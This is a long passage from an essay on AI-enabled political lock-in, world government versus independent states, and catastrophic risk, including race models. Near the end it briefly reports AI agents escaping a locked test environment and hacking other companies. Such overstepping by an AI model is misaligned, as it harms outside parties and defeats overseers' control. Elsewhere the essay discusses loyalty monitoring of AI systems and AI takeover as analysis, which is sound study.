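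Free movement avoids some of these difficulties because the places people prefer gain residents, as in Tiebout's model, without any office having to measure welfare. Tens of millions of Europeans crossed the Atlantic between 1850 and 1914, many of them for higher wages, cheaper land or religious freedom. But migrants judge a place by how good their own lives would be there. Much of the land that drew them had recently belonged to Native Americans, whose welfare did not count in the choice.

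## How one authority, or many, can become permanent

A common authority strong enough to steer competition between societies might also be strong enough to stay in power permanently. No government has done so yet. Hitler's Reich, which he promised would last a thousand years, lasted twelve. Whether a future attempt would also fail depends on what ended earlier governments, and on how many of those causes would still apply once machines can do the work of governing.

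### What has ended governments so far

*AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, lists four main causes of political change. Foreigners may invade, as the Spanish and their local allies invaded the Aztec empire. Leaders grow old and die, and their successors may want something different. New technology can change people's values, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism spread. And people inside the state may rebel.

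Outsiders can also unsettle a government without fighting it. Japan's rulers almost gave up firearms while the country was isolated, and took them up again after American warships arrived in 1853.

Nobody knows how much each cause matters. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the deaths of leaders did more than anything else to change the ideology of the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, because most dictators lose power in other ways first. Both may be right. Stalin and Mao had crushed everyone who might have overthrown them, so their deaths mattered more than an ordinary dictator's.

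### How AI could remove the internal causes

Rebellions tend to succeed when the army stands aside or joins in. In December 1989 Romania's army changed sides, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was executed three days later. If machines did the work of soldiers, police and officials, and reliably pursued the regime's aims, the regime would not depend on people who could desert it.

AI systems also need not die. A regime could keep copies of them in many places, so that no accident or assassin could destroy them all. These systems could preserve a founder's wishes in far more detail than writing can. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible what they think about genetic engineering, so believers have to work out an answer themselves and often disagree. A regime with AGI could store a whole mind, either an upload of the founder or an AI that had spent years learning the founder's views, and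 consult it whenever a new question arose.

Copying errors would hardly matter. Suppose that each copy of a digital record has a 1 percent chance of getting a particular digit wrong. The majority of five copies will be wrong about once in 100,000 times, and the majority of nine about once in 80 million. This works only if the errors are independent, which is why the copies should be far apart.

Learning is a harder problem, because an AI system can store everything perfectly and still change its mind. A system that runs a country has to keep learning about the world, and people's values often change when they learn something new. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

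- For an important decision, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original system, which has learned nothing since the founding. It would have to brief the copy, and the briefing might bias it, so it could brief many copies in different ways and let them argue.
- It could often reset the systems that do routine work, and have others that know less about the task watch them for signs of disloyalty.
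- If some argument kept changing the systems' minds, the regime could keep them away from it. A very cautious regime could halt philosophy altogether, and then technology.

All of this requires AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people give them, and nobody yet knows how to build them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because AI of roughly human ability would be enough and a regime without rivals could use slow and wasteful methods, such as studying one system for years before using it. If nobody solves even the easier version, they expect that AI systems with aims of their own will probably end up in charge.

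Hanson doubts that a long life brings fixed values. He replied to MacAskill's book on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members but often change what they stand for. Software does not age, but programmers keep changing it, and it gradually stops working well. These examples show that immortality is not enough to keep values fixed. They are weaker evidence against the precautions above, because no firm has been able to revive its founder, unchanged, and ask for a ruling.

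Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth and gives up growth and new technology, which they think could remain stable for millions of years. They consider it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens.

### The assumption of a dominant institution

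A country with loyal AI systems can still have foreign rivals. For this part of the argument, Finnveden and colleagues assume a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic dominance, can make as many reliably loyal AI systems as it likes, and tries to survive and keep its power for as long as possible. They argue that such an institution could last if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it, but they don't argue that this is likely to happen.

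The institution would need to watch everyone else, which would have been unaffordable in 2022. Renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses then cost around $10 an hour. At that price, one AI guard for each of the world's eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After a hundredfold fall, each guard would cost less than $900 a year. Much lighter surveillance might be enough, because the institution would only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into unclaimed parts of space.

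A dominant institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change its policies by voting, so it need not be a tyranny. A permanent order could also arise without anyone planning it from the start. If AI speeds up history, leaders who only want to stay in power for life may face as many wars and upheavals as their predecessors faced in centuries. They would have to make their governments much more stable, and making them even more stable might then take little extra effort.

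### Why free neighbours matter

In *The totalitarian threat*, Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether totalitarian states were bound to be short-lived or the world had just been lucky. In his account, they ended either in military defeat or when a new leader relaxed the system. Both depend on there being other countries. A regime that wants to keep up with its rivals has to let its future leaders travel, trade and read foreign science. They then see that people elsewhere are richer and happier, and some lose faith in the system. Boris Yeltsin, for example, visited an ordinary supermarket in Texas in 1989 and later wrote that its full shelves had filled him with despair for the Soviet people.

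A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours, so it could stagnate without anyone noticing. In an extract he posted on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan concluded that "the great danger is movement in the direction of world government". He most feared technology that helps solve the problem of succession, and AI systems that never die could do that.

Free neighbours don't always have this effect. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, although average income in South Korea is now more than twenty times higher. The family accepted poverty to keep the country isolated, and its nuclear weapons deter anyone who might remove it by force. China's leaders also learned from richer neighbours, but they reformed the economy while keeping the Communist Party in power. Caplan himself wrote on Econlib (2009) that the Soviet Union could have lasted forever with strict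 internal security and nuclear weapons, had Mikhail Gorbachev not tried to reform it. Comparison with free countries gave Soviet leaders a reason to change course but didn't force them to, and it would give later rulers less reason if AI made their countries equally rich.

Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand, according to a 2008 Econlib post. In the chapter, he lowered this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if it falls to one. These are guesses, as he says, but they show how much of the danger he attributes to unification. He also fears that exaggerated warnings of catastrophe will persuade people to unify. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of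 lasting totalitarianism below 1 percent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. It also warns about unification, but says that strong international institutions may be needed to prevent other disasters.

Hanson worries about a world government that is pleasant to live under. He long thought that existing forms of government were too clumsy to run the whole world, and that any world government they produced would soon fall apart. Futarchy, his proposal for governing with betting markets, might make large governments competent enough to last. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world government run this way and instructed to preserve itself and keep its residents happy. It might be very good at preventing rivals from arising while the population slowly shrank towards extinction. Residents would have no reason to revolt, and no other society would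 be left to show them an alternative.

### A model of tyranny and recovery

Invented numbers make it easier to see what this case for independent states depends on. Suppose a single world state has a 1 percent chance per century of becoming a permanent tyranny. Over 100 centuries, it has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of staying free and a 63 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny.

Now suppose there are ten independent states. Each has the same 1 percent chance per century of becoming a tyranny, but each tyranny has a 10 percent chance per century of becoming free again. In the long run, each state will spend 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 9 percent, of its time as a tyranny. The chance that all ten are tyrannies in a given century is (1/11)¹⁰, or about 1 in 26 billion. The chance that this happens at least once in 100 centuries is less than 1 in 250 million.

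That comparison changes both the number of states and their ability to recover. The first four rows of the table separate the two effects. The last two rows add a common shock, such as a war or a new technology, that turns all ten states into tyrannies at once. The shock has a 0.1 percent chance in any century, a tenth of each state's own risk.

| After 100 centuries | Average share of states under tyranny | Chance that all are tyrannies |
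|---|---|---|
| One state, no recovery | 63% | 63% |
| One state, 10% recovery | 9% | 9% |
| Ten states, no recovery | 63% | 1% |
| Ten states, 10% recovery | 9% | 1 in 26 billion |
| Ten states, 10% recovery, common shock | 10% | 0.15% |
| Ten states, no recovery, common shock | 67% | 10% |

Dividing the world into ten states does not by itself change the average person's chance of living under tyranny, but it makes it unlikely that every state is a tyranny at the same time. Recovery does lower the average person's chance. If Caplan is right, division makes recovery more likely, because a tyranny is more likely to recover when it has free neighbours. The world state in the first row cannot recover because it has no neighbours.

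For the same reason, the common shock is worse than the table suggests. It has a 9.5 percent chance of happening at least once in 100 centuries. The fifth row assumes that each tyranny can still recover without help, so the world usually has a free state again within a century or two. If recovery requires a free neighbour, the shock is permanent, and the risk of losing everything rises from less than 1 in 250 million to almost 1 in 10.

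In practice, what happens in one state depends heavily on what happens in others. Communists ruled one large country in 1917 and about a third of the world's people by the mid-1980s, partly because the Soviet army had installed communist governments across eastern Europe. Recoveries also come in clusters, and six of those governments lost their hold on power within a few months in 1989.

If AI reduces the chance of recovery to zero, having independent states only delays the worst outcome. On average, tyrants would rule more than six of the ten states after 100 centuries. After 500 centuries, the chance that they ruled all ten would be 94 percent, even without a common shock.

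The model also assumes that a world state is as likely to become a tyranny as a smaller one. It might be less likely, because it would have no foreign enemies, and these have given many would-be dictators their best excuse for emergency powers. If its risk were 0.2 percent per century, the chance of it becoming a tyranny within 100 centuries would be 18 percent. If no state can recover from tyranny, that is much better for the average person than ten states that each have a 63 percent chance of becoming one. But the risk might also be higher. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that favours spreading control of AI among many actors, argues that putting all power in one organisation makes the competition to lead it fiercer and gives ruthless people an advantage.

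### Whether many powers would stay many

A world of independent states protects people only while it lasts. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Balance of Power* (2025) that the forces that kept power dispersed are weakening. He starts with economies of scale. A company or country with twice the resources of another may make slightly more than twice the progress, and so have 2.02 times the resources a year later. If the ratio kept growing by 1 percent a year, it would reach ten to one in about 160 years, or in 16 years if AI made everything happen ten times faster.

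Two things have usually prevented this. Large organisations are hard to manage, and their knowledge spreads to others, which Buterin calls diffusion. Workers take their skills to other firms, competitors take products apart, and poor countries copy rich ones. Buterin thinks that automation is now making large organisations easier to manage, while diffusion is not keeping up. A nineteenth-century factory owner who bought a loom could open it and learn how to build another. People who use an AI model on a company's servers can't inspect it, so the company keeps control of the technology even as more people use it.

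His remedy is for governments to require more diffusion. The European Union already requires phone manufacturers to use a common charging port, which makes it harder for a company to tie customers to its own products. Governments can also ban contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, or tax products more heavily the more secret their workings are. Some software licences have a similar effect, because anyone who distributes an improved version of the program must share the improvements.

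A government can impose such rules on the companies in its territory, but it has little reason to share its most powerful technology with rival states. Buterin's remedy may therefore preserve competition between firms better than it preserves a balance between countries. It would also give more people access to dangerous tools, so he wants to pair it with technology that favours defence.

MacAskill and Hadshar describe how the balance between countries could end suddenly if the first project to build AGI used its lead to become a de facto world government. They think a private company is the least likely to succeed, because the company's own government starts with far more force, can watch what it is doing, and can take it over. A project led by a government would have no government above it. Other states could still threaten war, or refuse to sell it parts it needs to make advanced chips,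 until it gave them a copy of the AI. The threat over chips is realistic because some steps in the supply chain depend on very few companies. A single Dutch company, for example, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

The members of a coalition of governments could restrain one another, so the coalition would be less likely than a single government to become an autocracy. But it would be harder for outsiders to check, because it would be stronger than any one member and might include every country in the chip supply chain. States left out of the coalition might therefore act before it was finished, by stealing the technology, cutting corners on safety to catch up, or attacking.

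### The reply that free institutions prevent dominance

Goldstein and Salib object that nothing in history has met the definition of a dominant institution. They therefore think the main question about lock-in is how one could arise, which is more about politics than about what machines can do. Liberal democracies have elections, separate branches of government and individual rights to stop anyone from gaining that kind of power, and their citizens would have no obvious reason to agree to concentrate it permanently. Rival groups might make a bargain and build AI systems to enforce it forever, but people can already bind themselves through contracts and laws, as strongly and for as long as they choose.

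They also argue that democracy becomes more valuable as lock-in becomes easier. Voters only need to notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge, even if they don't know which policy is best. Being able to remove a bad ruler matters more if that ruler could live for centuries.

As Finnveden and colleagues note, the lack of precedents is weak evidence about the future, because a world government has been technically feasible for only a short time. The point about consent is stronger, at least for an institution that the world's powers would have to create by agreement. It does not apply to a project so far ahead that it no longer needs anyone's agreement. The institutions that Goldstein and Salib trust work inside countries. No court or legislature governs relations between the United States and China, and a balance of power between them depends on neither gaining a decisive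 lead.

Goldstein and Salib add that fixed values might do less harm than people fear. Markets can serve selfish people well, so a society whose morals never improved could still give its members more and more of what they want. They concede that this is less comforting to anyone who thinks a good life consists of something other than satisfied preferences.

### Many permanent regimes

Lock-in does not require a single ruler. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the political risks of AI, warns that AI could produce states that answer to nobody and are more stable than any before them. 80,000 Hours suggests that totalitarianism is most likely to shape the long-run future by becoming entrenched in one powerful country. That country could control its own people indefinitely and still influence matters that affect everyone, such as who settles space.

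Free neighbours might be unable to change a regime run by unchanging AI systems, because Caplan's mechanism works on the next generation of leaders and such a regime would not have one. Its neighbours could offer a better example for centuries without influencing anyone in power. If several states were run this way, the world would remain varied but lose its ability to correct mistakes, as in the two rows of the table where ten states have no chance of recovery.

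Agreements between states could have a similar effect. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals who do not trust each other could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise. This might end arms races, but if the compromise guaranteed every government's survival, it would also protect the worst governments.

Space settlement could make division permanent. If independent groups set off in different directions, they might soon be too far apart for any common authority to form. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill lists space settlement, the first immortal beings and the design of new kinds of beings among several events that are fairly likely within people's lifetimes and could have extremely lasting effects. All three could happen without a world government.

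Some people think that rivalry between states has already locked the world in, and that a world government would end this lock-in. Each state arms because the others might attack, and a state that stopped would risk conquest. A stronger power could guarantee everyone's safety, but no great power will hand over its weapons to create one. Values inside countries have changed enormously in the past two centuries, but great powers still prepare for war with one another.

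The last eighty years only partly support this. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, but now share a currency and an open border. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of the roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads of the mid-1980s, but they kept thousands and both are modernising them. Rivalry has eased in some places and returned in others, so it looks persistent but not permanent. Rivalry would be harder to escape if a short lead in AI could decide the contest, because slowing down would then be much riskier.

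### The long reflection

If any of these outcomes might be irreversible, it makes sense to think carefully before choosing one. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a *long reflection*, which MacAskill's book describes as "a stable state of the world in which we are safe from calamity". People would use it to debate what a good society looks like. MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before locking in any values or spreading to the stars.

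Goldstein and Salib doubt that free societies could stand still for so long. At a growth rate of 3 percent a year, the world economy would become more than 360 times larger in two centuries. If the reflection must come before such changes, societies would have to prevent even ordinary growth, and perhaps ban space settlement and new AI. If reflection means only that people keep arguing and changing their minds, free societies have done this for centuries.

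A superintelligent AI might do all the thinking in an hour, but it might reach conclusions that most people reject. Forcing people to accept them would be an unusual kind of tyranny. If the AI could only try to persuade them, the debate would continue at human speed.

A pause on irreversible choices would also be hard to enforce. It fails if a single capable state or company ignores it, since nobody can call back an expedition that has left for another star. Someone would have to be able to stop every such attempt anywhere in the world. Hanson objects to the long reflection, as he does to limits on competition between nations, because the power needed to enforce it could itself bring about lock-in. Similarly, Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could be open to change only through voting or moral argument, but that building it might require some of the same methods a tyrant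 would use. If such an authority had the same 1 percent chance per century of becoming a permanent tyranny as the world state in the model, a reflection of ten centuries would carry a risk of almost 10 percent.

States have sometimes agreed to postpone a choice with no authority above them. In 1959, the seven countries that had claimed parts of Antarctica signed a treaty with five others. The treaty left the claims unresolved, banned new ones and allowed its members to inspect each other's stations, and it still holds. But Antarctica is remote and frozen, and no country has had much to gain by breaking the agreement. A decisive lead in AI, or the first claim to another solar system, would be far more tempting.

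## How dangerous technology in many hands raises the risk of catastrophe

In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at Birmingham's medical school, died of smallpox, almost a year after the last natural case. An official inquiry concluded that the virus came from a smallpox laboratory in the same building, though nobody has established how it reached her. Over the next few years other laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, until only two, one American and one Soviet, officially kept any. Even if the other laboratories had been careful, each was one more place where an accident could have started an epidemic.

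Having many independent states poses a similar problem. It makes it less likely that everyone will live under the same tyranny, but if a technology is dangerous enough, it also increases the number of places where one mistake could harm the whole world.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that each of *N* independent actors has a chance *p* of causing a global disaster over some period. The chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of a disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 1 percent, the risk is 9.6 percent with ten actors and 63 percent with a hundred. The same arithmetic gave twenty experimenting societies an 88 percent chance of at least one success that could help everyone, but here adding actors raises the chance of a failure that harms everyone.

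A single authority that replaced all these actors would be safer if its own risk were lower than their combined risk. If each actor has a 1 percent risk, an authority that replaced ten of them could have a 9 percent risk and still be an improvement, and one that replaced a hundred would be slightly safer even with a 60 percent risk. But an authority with a 5 percent risk would be more dangerous than three such actors, whose combined risk is about 3 percent. The authority would also have to stop the others in practice. If it had a 2 percent risk and overlooked five of the hundred actors, the total risk would be about 7 percent.

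The formula can mislead if *p* changes along with *N*. Suppose a laboratory's experiments carry a 1 percent chance of disaster. If a hundred laboratories divide up the same experiments, and each has a 0.01 percent chance of disaster, the combined risk is still about 1 percent. More actors raise the risk when they do a greater total amount of dangerous work, or do it less carefully.

An average can also hide one actor who creates most of the risk. If 99 actors each have a risk of 0.01 percent and one has a risk of 20 percent, the total is about 21 percent, and making the 99 more careful would barely reduce it. The total also depends on whether the actors' risks are independent. If a hundred actors each had a risk of 1 percent but all used the same design, they might all be safe or all be unsafe, and the total could be as low as 1 percent. Variety helps societies find good arrangements but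 also makes a disastrous one more likely.

### Why well-meaning actors go too far

An actor can cause harm without being reckless or selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best for the world. Any of them can take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates the value of the action and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Because the estimates contain random errors, the most optimistic person effectively decides for the group, and in a large group that person is probably too optimistic, a problem known as the *unilateralist's curse*.

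Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person will then mistake the action for a good one 16 percent of the time. The table compares a group in which anyone can act with one that decides by majority vote.

| People who could act | Chance that someone acts alone | Chance that a majority approves |
|---|---|---|
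| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 11 | 85% | 0.4% |

The same people with the same information make far fewer mistakes if they vote, because their errors tend to cancel out.

Australia's rabbits are a historical example. Many landowners could have released wild rabbits in the 1850s, but the country had almost none until 1859, when a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and became the country's most hated pest.

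More recently, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics could already wash a father's sperm to avoid passing on the virus. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit on gene editing had declared that it would be irresponsible to make gene-edited babies before the technique was safe and society broadly agreed. Many laboratories had the skills to do it, and nearly all of them held back. By the time a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, a third edited child had been born.

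He said he wanted to help families affected by HIV, though ambition probably played a part too, so this is not a pure case of the curse. The harm was also limited, since the changes could spread only through the children's descendants. A *gene drive* could do more damage because it makes nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene, instead of the usual half, so the gene can spread through a wild population. A country that released mosquitoes with a gene drive would also be deciding for its neighbours, since the mosquitoes could carry the gene across borders.

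Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in such situations should be less willing to act alone. Talking to the others may help, but people do not always know who else could act, and sharing the information is sometimes itself dangerous. People can also correct for the curse without talking, if each asks how good the action would probably be if everyone else had judged it harmful, since one person's decision makes a difference only in that case. In one of the paper's examples, each person should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 0.54 when two people could act, or above 1 when four could.

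Vetoes create the reverse problem. If everyone has to agree, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group will reject too many good proposals. The United Nations Security Council often has this problem. Giving every country a veto over a new technology would prevent some disasters but also block many benefits.

One reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act without society's consent. An experiment by the Australian doctor Barry Marshall gives this view some support. In 1984 he drank a bacterial culture to show that bacteria, not stress, cause stomach disease. Most specialists thought he was wrong, and he later shared a Nobel Prize. But Marshall risked only his own health, whereas a gene drive or a new pathogen puts other people at risk. The case for acting alone is strong when the actor bears the consequences or others can undo them, and weak otherwise.

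### When numbers help

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low island where each family builds the sea wall along its own stretch of coast. In a storm, water comes over the lowest part of the wall and floods everyone. Hirshleifer called this kind of protection a *weakest-link* good, because it depends on whoever does least. With a *best-shot* good, only the greatest effort counts, as when several defense batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough to save a city.

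| Countries | Chance that all succeed, if each has a 90% chance | Chance that at least one succeeds, if each has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99.997% |

Inventing a vaccine is a best-shot problem. Only one country has to succeed, so it helps to have many trying. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, because every country has to succeed. Smallpox survived until Somalia, the last country with cases, got rid of it. Governing a dangerous technology usually involves both kinds of problem. Only one country has to work out how to test an AI system for dangerous abilities, but the test protects the world only if every country with such systems uses it.

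Hirshleifer found that people are less tempted to leave the work to others when they are providing a weakest-link good, such as an island's sea wall, which protects everyone only as well as its lowest stretch. A family that neglects its stretch floods its own house, while a missile-defense crew can hope that another crew will hit the missile. This finding depends on the islanders being alike. A poor family may be unable to afford its stretch, and a family on a hill may not care about flooding. The others may then have to pay for the missing stretch, as rich countries did when they helped fund smallpox vaccination abroad.

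### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

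The world has been lucky that a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had required only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could have tried to keep the method secret, but physicists elsewhere would soon have rediscovered it. Even if governments had banned glass, pieces of it would have lain around for decades, and sooner or later someone would have blown up a city.

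Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and they cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

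Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Kind | Imagined example | Who would cause the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb at home | The few people who want to |
| Type 2a | A surprise nuclear attack can destroy all of an enemy's weapons | Powerful states that are afraid to wait |
| Type 2b | Carbon emissions warm the world by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Millions of people leading ordinary lives |
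| Type 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Scientists who believed it was safe |

Reducing the number of states would help most with Type 2a, because a world with one government would have no enemy to attack first. It would help less with home-made bombs, since a world government with weak police would still miss some bomb-makers. Many separate states could also prevent such bombs, but only if every one of them had excellent police, which makes prevention a weakest-link good. A world government might make a Type 0 mistake just as readily as a single country would, because uniting states does not correct scientific errors. In 1954, for example, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of about 6 megatons of TNT, but it released 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave.

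Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. A general remedy would combine much stronger global governance with constant surveillance of everyone, both of which would be ideal tools for a tyrant. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

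### Defence instead of control

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) proposes to make the world less vulnerable without concentrating power. He argues for speeding up technologies that protect people and can work without central control. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin thinks free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy, and he expects either constant fighting or rule by the strongest when attack is easy.

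He illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Sensors in sewage detect the virus early, and people update their pocket air testers to recognise it. Laboratories everywhere receive open instructions for making a vaccine. Air filters that were already installed slow the spread, and 60 percent of people follow their testers' prompts to wear masks or stay at home. The outbreak ends in two months, although the same disease might have been five times worse than COVID-19 if it had struck in the early 2020s.

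How well this works depends on the disease. If air filters halve transmission and the 60 percent who follow the advice infect nobody, each case leads to a fifth as many new cases as it otherwise would (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). That would stop a virus that normally spreads from each person to four others, but not one as contagious as measles, which spreads to twelve or more among people without immunity.

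Defence also has to improve as dangerous abilities spread. Suppose a hundred groups each have a 1 percent chance of releasing a deadly virus, and defences stop 95 percent of releases. The defences cut the risk of at least one successful release from 63 to about 5 percent. If the technology becomes cheaper and a thousand groups have the same chance, the risk rises to 39 percent. To bring it back to 5 percent, defences would have to stop 99.5 percent of releases.

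Buterin thinks the best objection to his proposal is that there may not be enough time. If AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, people will have to slow down dangerous work as well as speed up defence. He would begin by making users, and sometimes companies, legally liable for harm their AI causes. He would also consider holding people liable if an AI takes over their poorly protected equipment, which would give them a reason to secure it. But liability does little to restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster involving superintelligence.

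If liability were not enough, he would support the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could require weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could shut down only one country's chips. This is a large concession to central control, even if the shutdown power were used only in an emergency. It would also give each body a veto, so the most pessimistic one could halt AI everywhere.

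Several kinds of evidence could help decide between Bostrom and Buterin. One, for pandemics, is how quickly people can respond. Scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but vaccination campaigns began only in December. If that delay shrank to a few weeks, Buterin's case would be much stronger.

The risk from software flaws depends partly on whether defenders repair them before attackers use them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found flaws in widely used programs that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The same ability can help programmers repair their software or help criminals break into it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies,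 a failure of defence that did not endanger civilisation.

At least one well-funded terrorist group has wanted to kill on a large scale and lacked mainly the skill. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but used a harmless vaccine strain. Two years later it released nerve gas in the subway and killed more than a dozen people. If new tools gave such groups the skill before defences improved, Bostrom's worry would be justified.

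The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent every year, there would still have been a 45 percent chance of avoiding one for eighty years. Past successes against smog and acid rain are also weak evidence, because people had decades to notice and fix those problems, and they can improve defences by trial and error only if they survive the errors.

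### How rivalry makes each actor less careful

So far each actor's risk has been fixed, but competition can raise it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

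A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now less safe, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), and at that safety level no team wants to change its choice. If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

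Doubling the number of teams therefore halves each team's precautions. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so it gives up little by making its own victory more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows its own capability, or if every team knows everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster when enmity is 1. A higher *μ* means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

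| Range of capability (*μ*) | Teams | Nobody knows anything | Teams know only their own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

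Information makes these races more dangerous because teams learn how close the contest is. With full information, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and the lead is usually smaller when there are more teams. Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk. In the second row, halving enmity lowers the risk with full information from 45 to 27 percent.

The teams in this model choose once and cannot respond to each other, whereas real companies and states can watch their rivals, make threats and bargain.

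### Whether rivals can slow down together

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day. According to the statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

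The signatories know the pressure firsthand, so their statement is good evidence that it exists. The statement is weaker evidence about what to do, because critics suspect that government limits would protect leading companies from new competitors.

Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all slowed down but each does better by racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) suggests that whether this is true depends on the winner's advantage, *W*. In its model, two countries can each race or join a moratorium. A racing country that wins avoids catastrophe with probability 0.85, whereas a country that pauses is completely safe. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*.

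Suppose, for example, that the countries are equally strong, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a country that races against a pausing rival wins 80 percent of the time. Each country's expected payoff is then as follows:

| | Small advantage (*W* = 0.25), rival pauses | Small advantage, rival races | Large advantage (*W* = 0.8), rival pauses | Large advantage, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
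| Race | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

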